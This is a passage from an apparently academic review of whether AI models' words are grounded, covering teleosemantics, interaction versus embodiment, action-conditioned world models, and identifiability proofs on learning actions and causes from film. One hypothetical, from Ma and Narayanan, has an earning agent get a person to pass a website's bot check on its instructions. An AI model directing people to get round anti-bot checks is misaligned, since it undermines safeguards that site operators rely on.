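Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* (2023) replied to the first draft of the paper. Harnad agrees that most words get their meaning indirectly, through other words. In earlier work on dictionaries, he and his colleagues estimated that someone who already knew about 1,000 words could learn all the rest from definitions. He argues that those 1,000 must be grounded directly, in the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. Otherwise, as in his Chinese dictionary example, the learner would go from one definition to another without ever learning what the words mean.

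Harnad uses this to answer a common comparison with blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what others tell them. He says they can learn from those descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own touch, hearing and movement. The same reply could also be made to the uranium example, since people who have never encountered uranium have experienced metal, heat and illness.

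Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models, unlike living things, depend completely on other people's contact with the world. They deny that this makes the chain of reference circular, because a chain that runs from a model through a text to someone who burned a hand on a cup ends at a cup. The two sides therefore disagree about whose contact with the cup is needed. Harnad asks whether words mean anything to the system itself, which he thinks requires the system to do its own recognising and handling. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the system's states are about cups at all.

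Some writers accept that training connects a model's words to things in the world but give that connection less weight. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because people supply all the grounding and the models can only lose some of it by making things up. Rhee calls model reference "derivative" because things in the world shape what people do, which shapes language, then training data, then a model's parameters. Rhee also doubts that reference is a single link from a word to a thing. People judge that a speaker means Paris in France, and not Paris in Texas, from how the speaker draws distinctions, accepts corrections and carries on the conversation, never by inspecting the speaker's mind.

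Harnad thinks a language model inside an independent robot might ground its words in what they refer to, if it could learn to recognise and handle things on roughly a human scale. He adds that nobody knows how many senses or what sort of body this would take. A multimodal model that can pick out cups in new photographs already has some of the required ability to recognise objects.

### Whose success does training reward?

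In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Florin Cojocariu of the University of Bucharest challenges the selection condition. Teleosemantics became known for its accounts of animals such as frogs. A frog whose cells misfire goes hungry, so selection comes directly from the world and the frog's own survival is at stake. In a language model's later training, a person reads an answer and approves or disapproves. The person is in touch with the world, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate it.

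*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the selected states track. It argues that they represent which words occur together before the later training, and what people believe after it. In the falling cup example, if every judge thought that a full cup falls much faster than an empty one, training would reward that false answer as strongly as a true one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common method, the score usually comes from a second network that imitates the judges, which adds one more step between the model and the cup.

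A defender can say that judges mostly approve of true answers because they are true, so facts about cups still help to explain which states survive training. This reply works well when judges can check the answer, but poorly when they share a mistake. The objection is weaker still when the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a program is scored on whether it passes its tests, or a robot on whether the cup it places stays upright. The objection therefore applies mainly to chatbots trained for approval. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things about it.

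Cojocariu's other main objection concerns the information condition. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, but nothing in a language model changes when a fire goes out. Fires are part of the history that produced the model's states, but those states are not coupled to any fire. In one of Cojocariu's examples, settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 times as strong. A cup that falls off a 75-centimetre table takes 0.63 seconds to land there, compared with 0.39 on Earth. The settlers soon adapt their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" to their new surroundings, but the model still recommends a walk in the fresh air.

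The example shows that the model is out of date, which is a serious fault in an adviser, but it doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, and such a map is still a map of Earth. The complaint also applies less to multimodal models than to text-only ones. When a model receives a live camera picture, its embeddings depend on what is in front of the lens and change when someone takes the cup away.

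Cojocariu does not think a camera helps, because of how models learn. A child meets cats one at a time, from one place, as creatures that scratch or purr, and learns the word "cat" only against that background. A model trained on huge batches of pictures in parallel has no such sequence of encounters, so on this account it starts with the word's place in language and never acquires the experience that came first for the child. This account requires a learner that encounters things over time and to whom they matter, which is much more than reference in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense requires. Cojocariu also holds that no test in language could distinguish such a learner from a sufficiently fluent system without that history, so a model's answers can't settle this part of the dispute.

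## The view that interaction is needed but a physical body is not

Cojocariu's learner encounters things over time, and those things matter to it. The interaction view also requires encounters, but they can happen in a simulated kitchen, a game or a folder of files. Ma and Narayanan (2026) give the most direct argument for this view in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*.

### Four abilities

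Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space. They define an agent as anything that senses and acts in a continuous loop, in physical or digital surroundings. Grounding means consistently linking a symbol to something outside the symbols, such as a cup or a piece in a computer game. They then look for abilities that would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence at once.

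1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, grasps causes and learns from experience.
2. An agent in a digital environment can have all four abilities.
3. Every ability except prediction requires grounding, and prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions.
4. Therefore, intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

To be motivated, an agent must prefer some states to others. A model that learns only which symbols follow which has no such preferences, so they have to come from something outside the symbols. Living things prefer states that help them survive, and some theories conclude that only an organism can be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal, and that a sufficiently demanding goal in a rich digital environment could replace it.

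People who hold this view think an agent learns about causes by changing something and observing the result, which requires surroundings that respond consistently. To learn from experience, the agent also needs a way to tell good states from bad and a way to reach better ones. Chess and Go programs have had both, and they became stronger than any human without a physical body.

But those programs can't hold a conversation, and a language model trained only on text has not acted, so these examples don't show that one system can have all four abilities. Ma and Narayanan therefore imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes, compares what each kind of work pays and does more of the best-paid kind. The person transfers money or gets past a website's check for bots,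 but only on the agent's instructions. Those steps require a bank account and proof of being human more than they require hands, so they barely weaken the example.

### How much the definition decides

Ma and Narayanan treat emotion, consciousness and the ability to invent new goals as features of human intelligence that are not required for intelligence in general. Kadambi and colleagues, who treat bodily needs as central, would therefore reject premise 1. Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

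They also use "prediction" in two senses. When they say that prediction needs no grounding, they mean predicting a signal, such as the next word of a text. When they derive the four abilities from the five definitions, they mean predicting what will follow from an action. A model could be excellent at predicting text but poor at predicting the results of its actions. Predicting those results probably needs grounding, since the agent has to connect its actions with changes in something outside its symbols. This makes prediction a weaker exception than premise 3 suggests, though it doesn't overturn the conclusion.

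People can learn some causes without intervening, so the claim about causes is too strong if it rules this out. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun notes that astronomers can't push a planet, yet they have models of planetary motion that he calls "kind of causal". People also learn causes from reports of what others tried. Acting may still be the easiest way to learn a cause, and sometimes the only one.

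Ma and Narayanan use the sampling theorem to answer critics who say that digital signals carry too little information. Under this theorem, a recording preserves a signal completely if it takes more than twice as many readings per second as the signal's highest frequency. A microphone that takes 16,000 readings a second can therefore capture sound below 8,000 hertz. However, finer sampling does not remove every ambiguity, since a sharper photograph of a cup still does not determine the cup's actual size.

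They give two answers to the objection about physical intuition. The first is that intelligence doesn't require it, since an agent can master a digital environment without knowing how cups fall. The second is that a system could acquire it without a body, since networks have learned concepts such as gravity from visual input alone. That evidence supports the observation view more than the interaction view. They concede that learning this way would be extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience may be the only practical route.

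That concession does little to weaken the case that a bodiless agent could be intelligent. It matters much more to whether a model can interpret a film of a falling cup as a person does, because the argument allows for an intelligent agent that knows nothing about cups.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, reaches a related position from engineering. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. He also thinks language carries too little information. In *World Models* (2026), he estimates that a four-year-old has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, against 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text for a typical language model. His 2024 figures gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model, so the comparison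 depends heavily on how he estimates the data from the eyes. It also counts everything the child saw, whether or not the child acted, so it supports learning from video as much as learning from action.

He sees action as necessary for a useful world model, which predicts the consequences of what the agent itself might do. This is an action-conditioned world model, and its basic form is

next state = predictor(current state, action)

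*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, built a small example in *LeWorldModel* (2026). An encoder turns each camera frame into an embedding, and a predictor uses that embedding and an action to estimate the next frame's embedding. The model is a JEPA, the design that Balestriero and LeCun analysed, so training brings the estimate close to the actual next embedding while keeping the embeddings spread out. The model then plans as follows.

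1. Compute embeddings for the current frame and for a picture of the goal.
2. Propose many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, run the predictor step by step to the end.
4. Measure how far each predicted result is from the goal, keep the best sequences, and propose new ones like them. Repeat this several times.
5. Carry out the first few actions, take a new frame and plan again.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 30 centimetres along a table. The table is 75 centimetres high, and its edge is 40 centimetres past the cup. For simplicity, let the embedding have two entries, how far the cup has moved and its height relative to the table top, both in centimetres. The goal is then (30, 0).

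| Two proposed pushes (cm) | Predicted result (cm) | Squared distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | (20, 0) | 100 |
| 14 and 14 | (28, 0) | 4 |
| 22 and 22 | (44, −75) | 5,821 |

The robot chooses the second plan and makes the first push. If the cup slides only 12 centimetres, the next frame shows this and the robot plans again from there. Without new frames, errors would build up, because each prediction starts from the one before.

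A model that only generates plausible video could produce a convincing film of any of the three outcomes. Given a picture of a hand beside a cup, it can't predict which outcome would follow from a 14-centimetre push, because its input doesn't include the push. *From language models to world models*, published by France's data protection authority, CNIL, makes a similar point about OpenAI's video generator Sora. Sora's videos are fixed, so nobody can use them to compare alternative actions.

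LeCun also says that world models should not generate video at all. When a camera pans round a room, no model can predict the exact texture of the carpet it reveals, and he wants models to leave such details out of their embeddings. This is separate from whether a model needs actions as input. Maes and colleagues list several video generators that take actions as input and can simulate games, so a model can generate pixels and still predict consequences. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports evidence that planning benefits from combining action inputs with prediction in embeddings.

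Others use the term "world model" more loosely. According to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li uses it to include learning how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. A model could do that without predicting the result of any action except moving the viewpoint.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun also said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions. That seems too strong for agents that work with files, since a language model can often describe what a command will do before running it. His objection that a pure language model chooses an action without searching through possible actions and their predicted results is easier to defend. He accepts that systems which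 generate many answers and pick the best do a primitive form of this search.

### Whose actions?

Maes and colleagues trained their model without rewards, on recorded frames and actions that other control programs had produced. The model could still learn what follows from a push, so the record of an action seems to matter more than who performed it. This is awkward for a strict version of the interaction view, which requires the learner itself to intervene.

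The recordings must cover the relevant actions, however. If none shows a cup going over the edge, the model has little basis for the third row of the table. A learner that chooses its own actions can find out by trying. LeCun describes babies of about eight months throwing toys from a high chair and watching them fall, as if checking that gravity applies to everything.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose combining learning from observation with learning from action. Observation gives a learner compact representations and predictions that make trial and error more efficient, and action lets it seek out informative data. They argue that engineers currently make most of the decisions about how a system learns, including what it trains on and when it switches from one kind of learning to the other.

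### What a simulator supplies

A simulator gives an agent surroundings that respond to its actions. It represents distances in known units, can supply input to several senses at once, and lets the agent make as many attempts as the computer can run. What the agent can learn about physical things still depends on what the simulator includes.

Contact is hard to include. Two fingers can hold a cup by its sides only if friction supports its weight, so each finger has to press with a force of at least

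N = m × g / (2 × μ)

where m is the cup's mass and μ measures how well the fingers grip. For a cup of 0.4 kilograms and a μ of 0.5, N is about 4 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25, N is about 8. In a simulator, μ is a number that someone entered. An agent that always trained with 0.5 and learned to press with 5 newtons would drop the wet cup. Engineers often vary such numbers at random during training, which helps, but only with the properties they thought to vary. Zidan and colleagues list the transfer of skills from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems.

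Wear is easy to overlook in a simulation. Rubber fingertips can become smoother after thousands of lifts, while simulated ones stay new unless a programmer makes them wear out. Mistakes also do no lasting damage, since a simulated arm that smashes a cup can start again with both intact. A simulator can include bodily signals like those that Kadambi and colleagues propose. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that such signals could help a learner decide when to explore, plan or act, but they warn that signals that work like pain would raise the question of whether the system has moral status.

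They also want simulators that are realistic and run faster than real time, because their plan involves millions of simulated lifetimes. These aims conflict, since calculating contact in more detail takes longer.

An engineer can instead train a network on video and use it as the simulator, but then the agent learns the network's mistakes. Some of the video generators that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested made balls fall as if gravity were about 2 metres per second squared. In such a generator, a cup would take 0.87 seconds to fall from a 75-centimetre table. An agent that practised catching cups there would expect more than twice the 0.39 seconds that the fall takes in a real kitchen.

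### Files and cups

A file on a computer is a real file, whereas a simulated cup only represents a real cup. An agent that edits files therefore interacts with what the word "file" refers to as directly as a person lifting a cup interacts with the cup.

Suppose the agent deletes a file called notes, lists the folder's contents and finds the file gone, then later gets an error when it tries to open the file. It can connect "delete" with a change it made, and learn that a spare copy would have prevented the loss. It also has an exact record of its own commands, which partly serves the function of an efference copy. If a file changes when the agent has issued no command, something else must have changed it.

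The table compares what three agents could ground through their own actions, leaving aside anything they learn from text or pictures.

| Concept | Agent that edits files | Arm in a simulator | Physical arm with touch sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting and copying a file | Yes | No | No |
| A change caused by its own action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance and reach | No | Yes, within the simulation | Yes |
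| Weight and slipperiness | No | Only as programmed | Yes |
| Thirst | No | Only as a programmed variable | Only as a programmed variable |

Some words apply to both digital and physical things but imply different behavior in each. A full disk can't store more data, while a full cup overflows if more is poured in. A file can be copied into a second folder, but a cup can be in only one cupboard at a time. An agent that learned "full" and "in" only from files would need to learn much more about how physical objects behave before it could carry a cup of coffee.

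An agent that works through a screen can learn how windows and pages respond to it, but scrolling and zooming give it no information about depth in a photograph. When it scrolls past a photograph of a table, the cup and the wall behind it shift by the same number of pixels, as they would if both were painted on one flat surface. Zooming makes both larger and reveals nothing behind the cup. In a three-dimensional game, the agent can learn about depth because it can move the viewpoint.

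An agent could run on a server and control a robot arm in another building, receiving the arm's camera pictures and force readings. Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent is independent of the hardware it runs on, so it is unclear whether they would call this one embodied. Either way, it could learn that a wet cup needs a firmer grip. For learning concepts such as weight and slipperiness, access to real forces seems to matter more than where the agent runs.

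## Can observation alone reveal space, action and cause?

The observation view and the interaction view disagree partly about how much a given kind of data leaves undetermined, and mathematics can answer that question. A feature of the world is identifiable from a kind of data if, in principle, no rival explanation would fit equally well given enough of that data. A single photograph does not make a cup's size identifiable, but a film of the cup falling does if the viewer knows the frame rate.

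Proofs of this kind concern an ideal learner, often with unlimited data, so they show what is possible, not what a real network will learn. They also rest on assumptions about the world, and a small change in those assumptions can make an impossible problem easy.

### Space from scrambled signals

In 1895 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a brain that receives only nerve signals could arrive at geometry. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) summarises his answer. Some changes in the signals happen without any command to the muscles, but a command can cancel them. When a cup slides 10 centimetres to the right, a person can restore the earlier view of the cup by moving their head the same distance to the right. Poincaré called such changes displacements and thought that the idea of space comes from them. The number of independent displacements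 also shows how many dimensions space has. A flat surface allows three (two slides and a turn), and three-dimensional space allows six (three slides and three turns).

*Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) explains why cancelling works as a test. A perceiver that starts with no knowledge of its body can't tell which signals concern position and which concern colour or its own sensors. It can only distinguish changes that happen while it sends commands from changes that happen while it keeps still. But some changes can happen in either case, and those are the spatial ones.

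| Change, with only a cup in view | Where it starts | Can the other side cause the same change in the signals? |
|---|---|---|
| The cup slides to the right | Surroundings | Yes, if the head moves left |
| The cup changes colour | Surroundings | No |
| The head moves left | Perceiver | Yes, if the cup slides right |
| One eye becomes less sensitive | Perceiver | No |

Laflaquière and colleagues point out that the test assumes the motor abilities that animals and robots usually have. A creature that could repaint a cup as easily as it turned its head could also cancel changes of colour.

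In *Perception of the structure of the physical world* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rat's head surrounded by nine small lights. Each eye had 40 light-sensitive cells, each ear had one sound sensor, and the rat had eight whiskers. The researchers mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 numbers, so that no number belonged to any one sense. They also mixed the program's 300 output numbers at random into 16 controls. Six of these set the position and orientation of the head, and the other ten set the direction of gaze, the pupil and the eyelids of each eye. The program had no information about this wiring.

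1. While the lights stayed still, it sent small random commands and measured how its inputs changed. The changes varied in 14 independent ways. There were not 16, because opening the pupil and opening the eyelids both simply let more light into the eye.
2. It then held its commands constant while the lights moved. The inputs now varied in 27 independent ways, because each of the nine lights could move in three directions.
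3. It pooled the two sets of changes. If they had nothing in common, the pool would vary in 14 + 27 = 41 ways. It varied in only 35, so 41 − 35 = 6 ways belonged to both sets.

The same subtraction applies to two flat sheets that cross in a room. Each sheet has two dimensions and the room has three, so the sheets meet in a line, which has 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension.

The six shared changes are the rigid movements of three-dimensional space. Moving the head forwards changes the signals just as moving all nine lights towards a still head would. The other eight changes that the rat could cause came from turning one eye or letting more light into it, and no movement of the lights has the same effect. The rat also could not reproduce the effect of one light moving while the others stayed put. The program used the six shared changes to calculate commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas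 its earlier random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way.

As with a shuffled optic nerve, the scrambling did no harm, because it never made two different situations look the same. But the method needs the lights to keep still during the first stage and the rat to keep still during the second. The rat's senses must then also register every change in the surroundings, and in this simulation they responded without delay.

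This is good evidence for one part of the action view, that a system can discover the structure of space by acting, with no prior knowledge of it. It doesn't show that a learner has to act. A second program could find the number 6 from recordings of the rat's inputs in both stages, as long as they were labelled by stage. It would not learn which commands move the head in a straight line, and without the labels it would have 35 kinds of change and no way to divide them by this method. A film without a record of the camera's movements is like the unlabelled recordings. Engineers normally avoid this problem by building in the assumption that the input comes from a camera in three-dimensional space, so the program doesn't have to discover the structure of space as the rat did.

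### What shuffled pictures leave out

Many image models train on separate photographs, which don't show the order of events. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that such images alone don't determine how actions change the world. For example, pressing a button might cycle one lamp through red, green and blue, and another through red, blue and green. Both lamps show the same three colours, so a shuffled pile of photographs could have come from either, however large the pile. With k colours there are (k − 1)! possible cycles, which is 2 for three colours and 362,880 for ten.

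An experiment with a disc moving around a square illustrated the point. When the disc leaves on one side, it comes back on the opposite side. A network trained on still pictures learned the disc's horizontal and vertical position. It could not learn that one step to the right from the right-hand edge leads to the left-hand edge, because the two edges are far apart in the pictures. A second network learned the steps from transitions, each made up of a picture, an action and the next picture. In another version, a single network trained on transitions learned to represent the disc's position in each direction as an angle on a circle, which takes two numbers per direction, or four in all. A network trained on stills used only two of the four numbers available to it.

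The paper's title says that this kind of learning requires interaction, but in the paper interaction means training on transitions instead of stills. The proof doesn't require the learner to have chosen the actions. A film of the lamp would show the order of the colours to someone who had never touched the button. If the lamp had two buttons, one for each direction, the film would show red turning to green and, later, green turning to red, but not which button someone had pressed.

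### Inferring actions from film

Robot researchers face the two-button problem on a large scale, since the web is full of films of people handling things, and almost none of these films record the actions as data. One response is to infer a latent action, a stand-in for the unrecorded action, from the change between two frames. The usual method trains two networks together:

latent action = inverse network(frame, next frame)

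predicted next frame = forward network(frame, latent action)

Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. The latent action has to be small, such as one of a few codes. Otherwise it could contain the whole next frame, and the forward network could copy it out. Once trained, the inverse network can label a large collection of films with codes, and a few recordings labelled with the true actions then show which code goes with which command.

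Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, compare the difficulty of inferring causes from film to undoing a square. Both 1 and −1 have the square 1, so the result doesn't show which number was squared. Film loses information in two similar ways. Different physical changes can look the same, as when a plain round cup turns on the spot and appears not to move. Different causes can also produce the same physical change. A lift door opens whether someone inside or someone on the landing pressed the button.

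Nam and colleagues therefore gave up on recovering the true action from film alone. Their system learns a vocabulary of small visible changes, such as a shifted edge or a slight rotation, and combines them into a latent action. It then needs some recordings with true actions, in this case 32, to connect the latent actions with commands. On simulated walking and running figures, a program converted these latent actions into true commands much more accurately than it converted an older method's.

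Under stricter conditions, though, actions can be identified from film. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves this for actions from a fixed list, in a world where the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame. If four conditions hold, a suitably trained inverse network with enough codes and unlimited film will assign each action one code of its own.

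| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same action has similar results in similar scenes | A code can switch meaning between two scenes that are nearly identical |
| Different actions always have visibly different results | A gentle grip and a firm one get the same code |
| The scenes in which people take a given action form one connected range | A code can mean "left" in one group of scenes and "right" in another |
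| Any two actions both occur in some of the same scenes | One code can cover two different actions |

The last condition implies that people who always do the same thing in the same situation provide poor training data for this kind of learner, however skilful they are. If the people in the films always push nearby cups and always lift cups that are farther away, the forward network can predict what will happen from the cup's position without using the latent action. The inverse network then need not learn to distinguish pushing from lifting.

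Lachapelle's proof also doesn't allow for chance. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, does, and gives the example of a film of a television that sometimes changes channel. The set might be faulty, or someone out of view might have a remote control. Suppose the channel changes half the time. The viewer might take two actions equally often, one that always changes the channel and one that never does. Or the two actions might change it three-quarters and one-quarter of the time, which also gives a half, since ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. More film of the same viewer wouldn't show which explanation is right.

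Film of several viewers can, if it records who is watching. If identical televisions change channel more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be doing something. Schur writes the chance of each next frame, for a given viewer, as

P(next | now, viewer) = Σ P(next | now, action) × P(action | now, viewer)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The first factor is the same for everyone and the second varies from person to person. Say that the channel changes in 2 per cent of minutes for someone who never presses the button, in every minute for someone who always does, and in 51 per cent of minutes for a third person. The third person must press it half the time, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51.

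The film doesn't record who presses, so more than one explanation fits it, and the method selects the least extreme pair of actions that accounts for every viewer. This gives the right answer here because two of the viewers are at the extremes. If the film showed only people whose channels changed in 20 and 60 per cent of minutes, the result would be one action that changes the channel 20 per cent of the time and another that changes it 60 per cent of the time. With two possible actions, the proof therefore requires one viewer who always presses and another who never does, in every situation. The requirement is looser with more actions, but viewers must still differ a great deal, and there must be at least as many viewers as actions.

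Economists reason similarly when they use an instrumental variable, which changes who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. The argument fails if viewers differ in some other respect, for instance if the people who press most also own the faultiest sets. The method also recovers actions without their names, so it might call pressing "action 2". Researchers can name the actions using a few recordings where the true actions are known.

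These proofs weaken the strict claim that a learner must act before it can know what actions do. They also show that film alone is not enough, because each proof assumes something more, such as varied behaviour, known identities or a world without chance. Films from the web are not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

### Which part of the scene responds

Films also contain changes unrelated to the person acting, such as passers-by crossing the background, leaves moving and the light changing. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved one encouraging and one discouraging result about how such changes affect learning from video.

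If the irrelevant variation in a set of films changes independently from frame to frame, like the grain in a dark picture, and the films cover the possible situations well, a network that learns to predict later frames will also learn to recognise the situation the agent is in. A program can then use this to learn new tasks efficiently. Backgrounds that change gradually by rules of their own, such as geese walking across a park, are harder to handle. For some worlds like this, no compact summary learned from video is good enough for later tasks, however much video is available.

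Misra and colleagues explain the difficulty with the example of a video showing many identical mazes, each with a figure moving through it. The learner will later control one of the figures, but nothing in the video shows which. A learner with a record of the actions could find the figure whose movements match them. Without that record, it has to keep track of every maze. If each maze has 10 positions, the learner needs only 10 states to describe its own, but 16 mazes together have 10¹⁶ possible combinations of positions.

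The mazes were chosen as a worst case that would defeat any method, and Misra and colleagues expect many natural cases to be easier. In a three-dimensional game, for example, the player's own movement usually changes the picture more than anything else does. Their experiments fall between these extremes, adding ten coloured diamonds that drift along fixed paths to a simple maze game and a shooting game. With the diamonds present, networks that had learned to tell whether two frames came from the same film were useless for the games, probably because they could do this by following the diamonds alone. Networks that had learned to predict later frames still helped, though much less in the maze game. A network trained with recorded actions continued to do well.

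The film of the mazes shows how figures move through them, but not which figure the learner controls. Because this concerns the learner's own place in the scene, it matters a great deal for a robot but much less for a model that only describes what happened.

Latent actions have the same problem. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simplified version of the method behaves like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a hand's movement contributes a variance of 1 to the change between frames, a crowd behind it contributes 4, and the latent action is a single number. Encoding the crowd leaves an average squared error of 1, while encoding the hand leaves 4, so training favours the crowd.

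In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a latent action model on film of real robots. They paired each film with a version in which a simulated robot of a different type made the same movements. They gave the inverse network a frame of the real robot and the next frame from the simulated version, then had the forward network use the resulting latent action to continue the film of the real robot. If the latent action had described only the movement, the network would have shown the real robot moving. Instead it drew something close to the simulated robot, so the latent action also contained information about the robot's appearance.

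A few true action labels help with this, as do pictures of the same event from several viewpoints. Lee and colleagues prove that such remedies push the latent action to stay the same when only the background differs. Replacing raw pixels with embeddings from an image network that mostly ignores the background also helps. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gets a similar benefit from differences between people, as Schur does. In the settings they study, films of two agents that behave differently are enough to separate what the agents control from the background, and the number of films needed does not directly depend on how complicated the background is.

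### Several causes, one set of observations

Suppose a lamp and a radio in a kitchen always go on and off together. The lamp might power the radio, the radio might power the lamp, or one switch might control both. All three arrangements produce the same observations, so telling them apart requires an intervention. Forcing the lamp off silences the radio only in the first arrangement. Thomas uses these three arrangements to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on observations converge on one representation of reality. A representation that captured every regularity in the observations would still not predict whether forcing the lamp off silences the radio.

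*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much observation can leave out. In one construction, a single source feeds the first of n lamps, and each other lamp copies one that is already connected. The lamps are always all on or all off, so watching them doesn't reveal which of the nⁿ⁻¹ possible wirings connects them. There are 9 possible wirings for three lamps and a billion for ten. Forcing each lamp off in turn reveals the wiring, because that lamp and everything downstream of it go dark.

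A second construction leaves even more possibilities open. A main switch, which is on half the time, feeds two rows of m lamps. Each lamp in the back row lights only if the main switch is on and every front-row lamp wired to it is lit. Any front lamp may be wired to any back lamp, so there are m² possible wires and 2^(m²) possible wirings. With ten lamps in each row, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Someone who only watches will always see everything on or everything off, so however long they watch, their chance of guessing the complete wiring stays at one in 2¹⁰⁰.

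Ten interventions are enough to find the whole wiring. The experimenter holds one front lamp off, waits until the main switch comes on, and notes which back lamps stay dark, since those are wired to that front lamp. The experimenter then does the same for each of the other front lamps. Emadi proves that no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten interventions.

These lamps are also a worst case because they always change in step. Real lamps burn out, and if one front lamp fails and three back lamps go dark with it, a patient observer learns something that the ideal lamps would never show. Emadi works out how far assumptions of this kind help. If every combination of states sometimes occurs, chance affects each variable independently, and the observer already knows which variables directly affect which, then observation determines the result of every intervention. Without that knowledge,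 the observations can still fit every possible causal ordering of the variables, and ten variables have 3,628,800 orderings. Some stronger assumptions let observation identify the causes, for example that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that does not follow a bell curve.

Hidden common causes are harder to detect. A power surge could burn out a front lamp and a back lamp that have no wire between them, and Emadi shows that hidden causes can leave an observer unable to determine the effects of interventions, even with the causal diagram. Film adds the order of events, which rules out many explanations. If a cup breaks after it falls, the break didn't cause the fall. But order doesn't reveal a common cause. Lightning flashes before thunder sounds, but the same electrical discharge causes both, so blocking the flash with curtains doesn't stop the thunder.

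Intervening also has limits. Emadi describes two systems that give the same results in every possible experiment but still differ. In one house, a lamp is on or off each night according to a hidden coin toss, and its switch does nothing. In the other, the switch reverses the result of the toss. Whichever way anyone sets the switch, the lamp in either house is on half the time. But if the lamp was off last night, moving the switch would have turned it on only in the second house. So interacting with a system can't guarantee complete knowledge of its causes, however many experiments are run.

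### Whose intervention?

Emadi's proof does not depend on who holds the lamp off, so a program with records of the ten experiments could work out the wiring as well as the person who did them. In this sense the mathematics supports the observation view, provided that the recordings contain interventions. People's films and writings contain many interventions.

However, the records must describe or at least show what someone did. A film of only the back row would show some lamps dark on some nights, but not that anyone had touched the front row. The records must also include the right experiments. If only nine of the ten front lamps have been held off, the wires from the last one are still unknown, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible wirings. A learner that can act only has to hold off the tenth lamp to find out which is correct.

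Acting also helps because people act for reasons that recordings may leave out. People tend to grip wet cups harder, and wet cups slip more often. A learner with perfect records of grip force and dropped cups, but not of which cups were wet, might find that firm grips and drops go together and conclude that gripping firmly makes a cup slip. Several of the proofs about film avoid a related difficulty by assuming that the people in it never base their actions on irrelevant parts of the scene. A robot that sets its grip at random removes the link between wetness and grip. Records from another robot that did the same would work just as well.

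## What people and animals learn without their own movement or without a sense

Animals and people learn from limited data, with brains that evolution has already shaped, unlike the ideal learners in proofs about identifiability. Some have grown up without something that is important according to the action view, such as walking around in the light or having arms, and others have never been able to see. If acting and sensing for oneself are necessary, these learners should fail to learn something that others learn.

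### The kitten that rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment in this debate in 1963. They kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when each pair went into a carousel surrounded by stripes. One kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a small box on the opposite arm. A linkage made the box copy the walking kitten's movements, so both kittens' views changed in nearly the same way.

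Held and Hein then tested the kittens on the visual cliff, a raised board across a sheet of glass. A patterned surface lies just beneath the glass on one side of the board and far below it on the other, so one side looks like a small step and the other like a dangerous drop. Each kitten climbed down from the board 12 times. The walkers chose the shallow side in all 120 descents and the riders in 64 of 120, where random choice would give about 60. Two of the riders had spent 126 hours in the apparatus, and this long exposure had not helped them. Held and Hein then let eight riders move about freely in a lit room for 48 hours, and all eight behaved normally when tested again.

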